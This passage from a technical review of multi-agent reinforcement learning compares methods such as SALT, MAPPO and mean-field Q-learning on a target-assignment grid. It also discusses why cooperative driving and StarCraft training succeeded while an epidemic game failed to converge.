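Pezzetti and colleagues also compared several methods with seven agents on an 11-by-30 grid. One was mean-field Q-learning, a version of Yang and colleagues' mean-action method. The table gives the average distance, in squares, between the agents' final positions and the targets under the best possible pairing. The ranges cover several types and levels of noise.

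| Method | Final distance from targets |
|---|---|
| SALT, four versions | 0.02–0.14 |
| MAPPO | 0.96–1.23 |
| IPPO | 1.06–1.46 |
| HAPPO | 1.31–1.40 |
| QMIX | 2.33–2.98 |
| VDN | 2.60–3.66 |
| Mean-field Q-learning | 2.72–3.50 |

Mean-field Q-learning did much worse than MAPPO or IPPO. The mean action is a poor summary for this task because it can show that half the team is moving right, but not which targets they are heading for. Averaging may not be the only problem, since QMIX and VDN, which also learn action values but don't average the actions, did about as badly. HAPPO finished slightly behind MAPPO here, although it had beaten MAPPO on every task that Kuba, Chen and colleagues tried.

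Swarms are a more natural setting for mean-field methods. *Learning Decentralized Partially Observable Mean Field Control for Artificial Collective Behavior* (Cui, Hauck et al., 2024) considers problems in which the team's reward depends only on the distribution of agents' states, called the mean field. In one problem, moving agents have to align their directions while seeing only nearby agents. During training, an upper-level policy takes the mean field as input and outputs a rule that every agent uses to act on its own observations. If this policy is deterministic, the mean field evolves predictably in the infinite-population model, so the sequence of rules can be fixed in advance and agents don't need to observe the mean field when they act.

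Cui and colleagues describe the results as "on par with state-of-the-art MARL", so ordinary methods did about as well even on problems that suit the mean-field approach. On sparse networks, Fabian and colleagues' planner clearly beat IPPO, though it had more information. The agents in all these comparisons cooperate, so the results don't show which approach brings selfish agents closer to equilibrium.

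### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Agents | Interests | How agents affect one another | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO and MAPPO in StarCraft | Up to 27 | Shared | Strongly, within one battle | Matched more elaborate methods |
| Self-play driving | Up to 150 | Separate but mostly compatible | Strongly, at close range | Beat earlier methods on three benchmarks |
| Independent learners in the chase game | 4 | Mixed | Strongly | Did not learn to cooperate or compete |
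| MAPPO on the target grid | 8 | Shared | Only through the choice of targets | Below 70% success |
| MAPPO on the epidemic game | Unknown | Separate and partly opposed | Through infection, probably from dozens of neighbours | Did not converge |

Success is more consistently associated with compatible interests than with small populations. In driving, a collision hurts both drivers, and a car usually benefits when others drive predictably. In the epidemic game, one agent's precautions make another's less worthwhile, which can make best responses cycle. Drivers' interests sometimes conflict too, since each would like the other to give way, but two cars at a junction are almost never in identical situations, so a shared policy can send one first without randomising. Healthy agents on an Erdős–Rényi network all face the same choice at a given time, and in the simplified game a shared policy has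 to randomise at exactly the right rate. This difference could matter more than the number of agents, though no experiment has isolated it.

The target grid is the exception, because its agents share an objective and barely interact. Weak interaction evidently doesn't help much if the agents still have to divide up distinct tasks.

The range of interactions may also matter. In Gigaflow, each agent observes at most its 20 nearest neighbours within 200 metres during training, even when there are 150 agents on the map. Adding cars to a large map doesn't necessarily give each driver more cars to respond to, whereas in a dense epidemic network every new agent may infect many others.

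Parameter sharing doesn't distinguish the two groups. The cars used a shared policy, and so did the independent learners in many of the games Lee and colleagues tested. Parameter sharing probably helps most when a task needs a huge amount of data.

The amount of data mattered in driving. After a billion steps, training would have looked like a failure at merging, but 100 billion steps largely fixed the problem. MAPPO trained for 2 billion steps on the target grid, so it might have improved with more. But SALT succeeded with the same number of steps, so a better formulation of the problem can make a large amount of data unnecessary. More data might not help the epidemic run, since it would not stop the agents from overshooting together.

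The successes and failures were judged by different measures. The driving and StarCraft studies report scores and win rates, and the grid study reports how many agents reach a target. Individual cars may still gain by deviating from a policy that drives 3 million km without an incident, and the epidemic policy that never settled may have stayed fairly close to equilibrium. Neither the driving study nor the epidemic study measured exploitability for these policies, so their results can't be compared on that basis.
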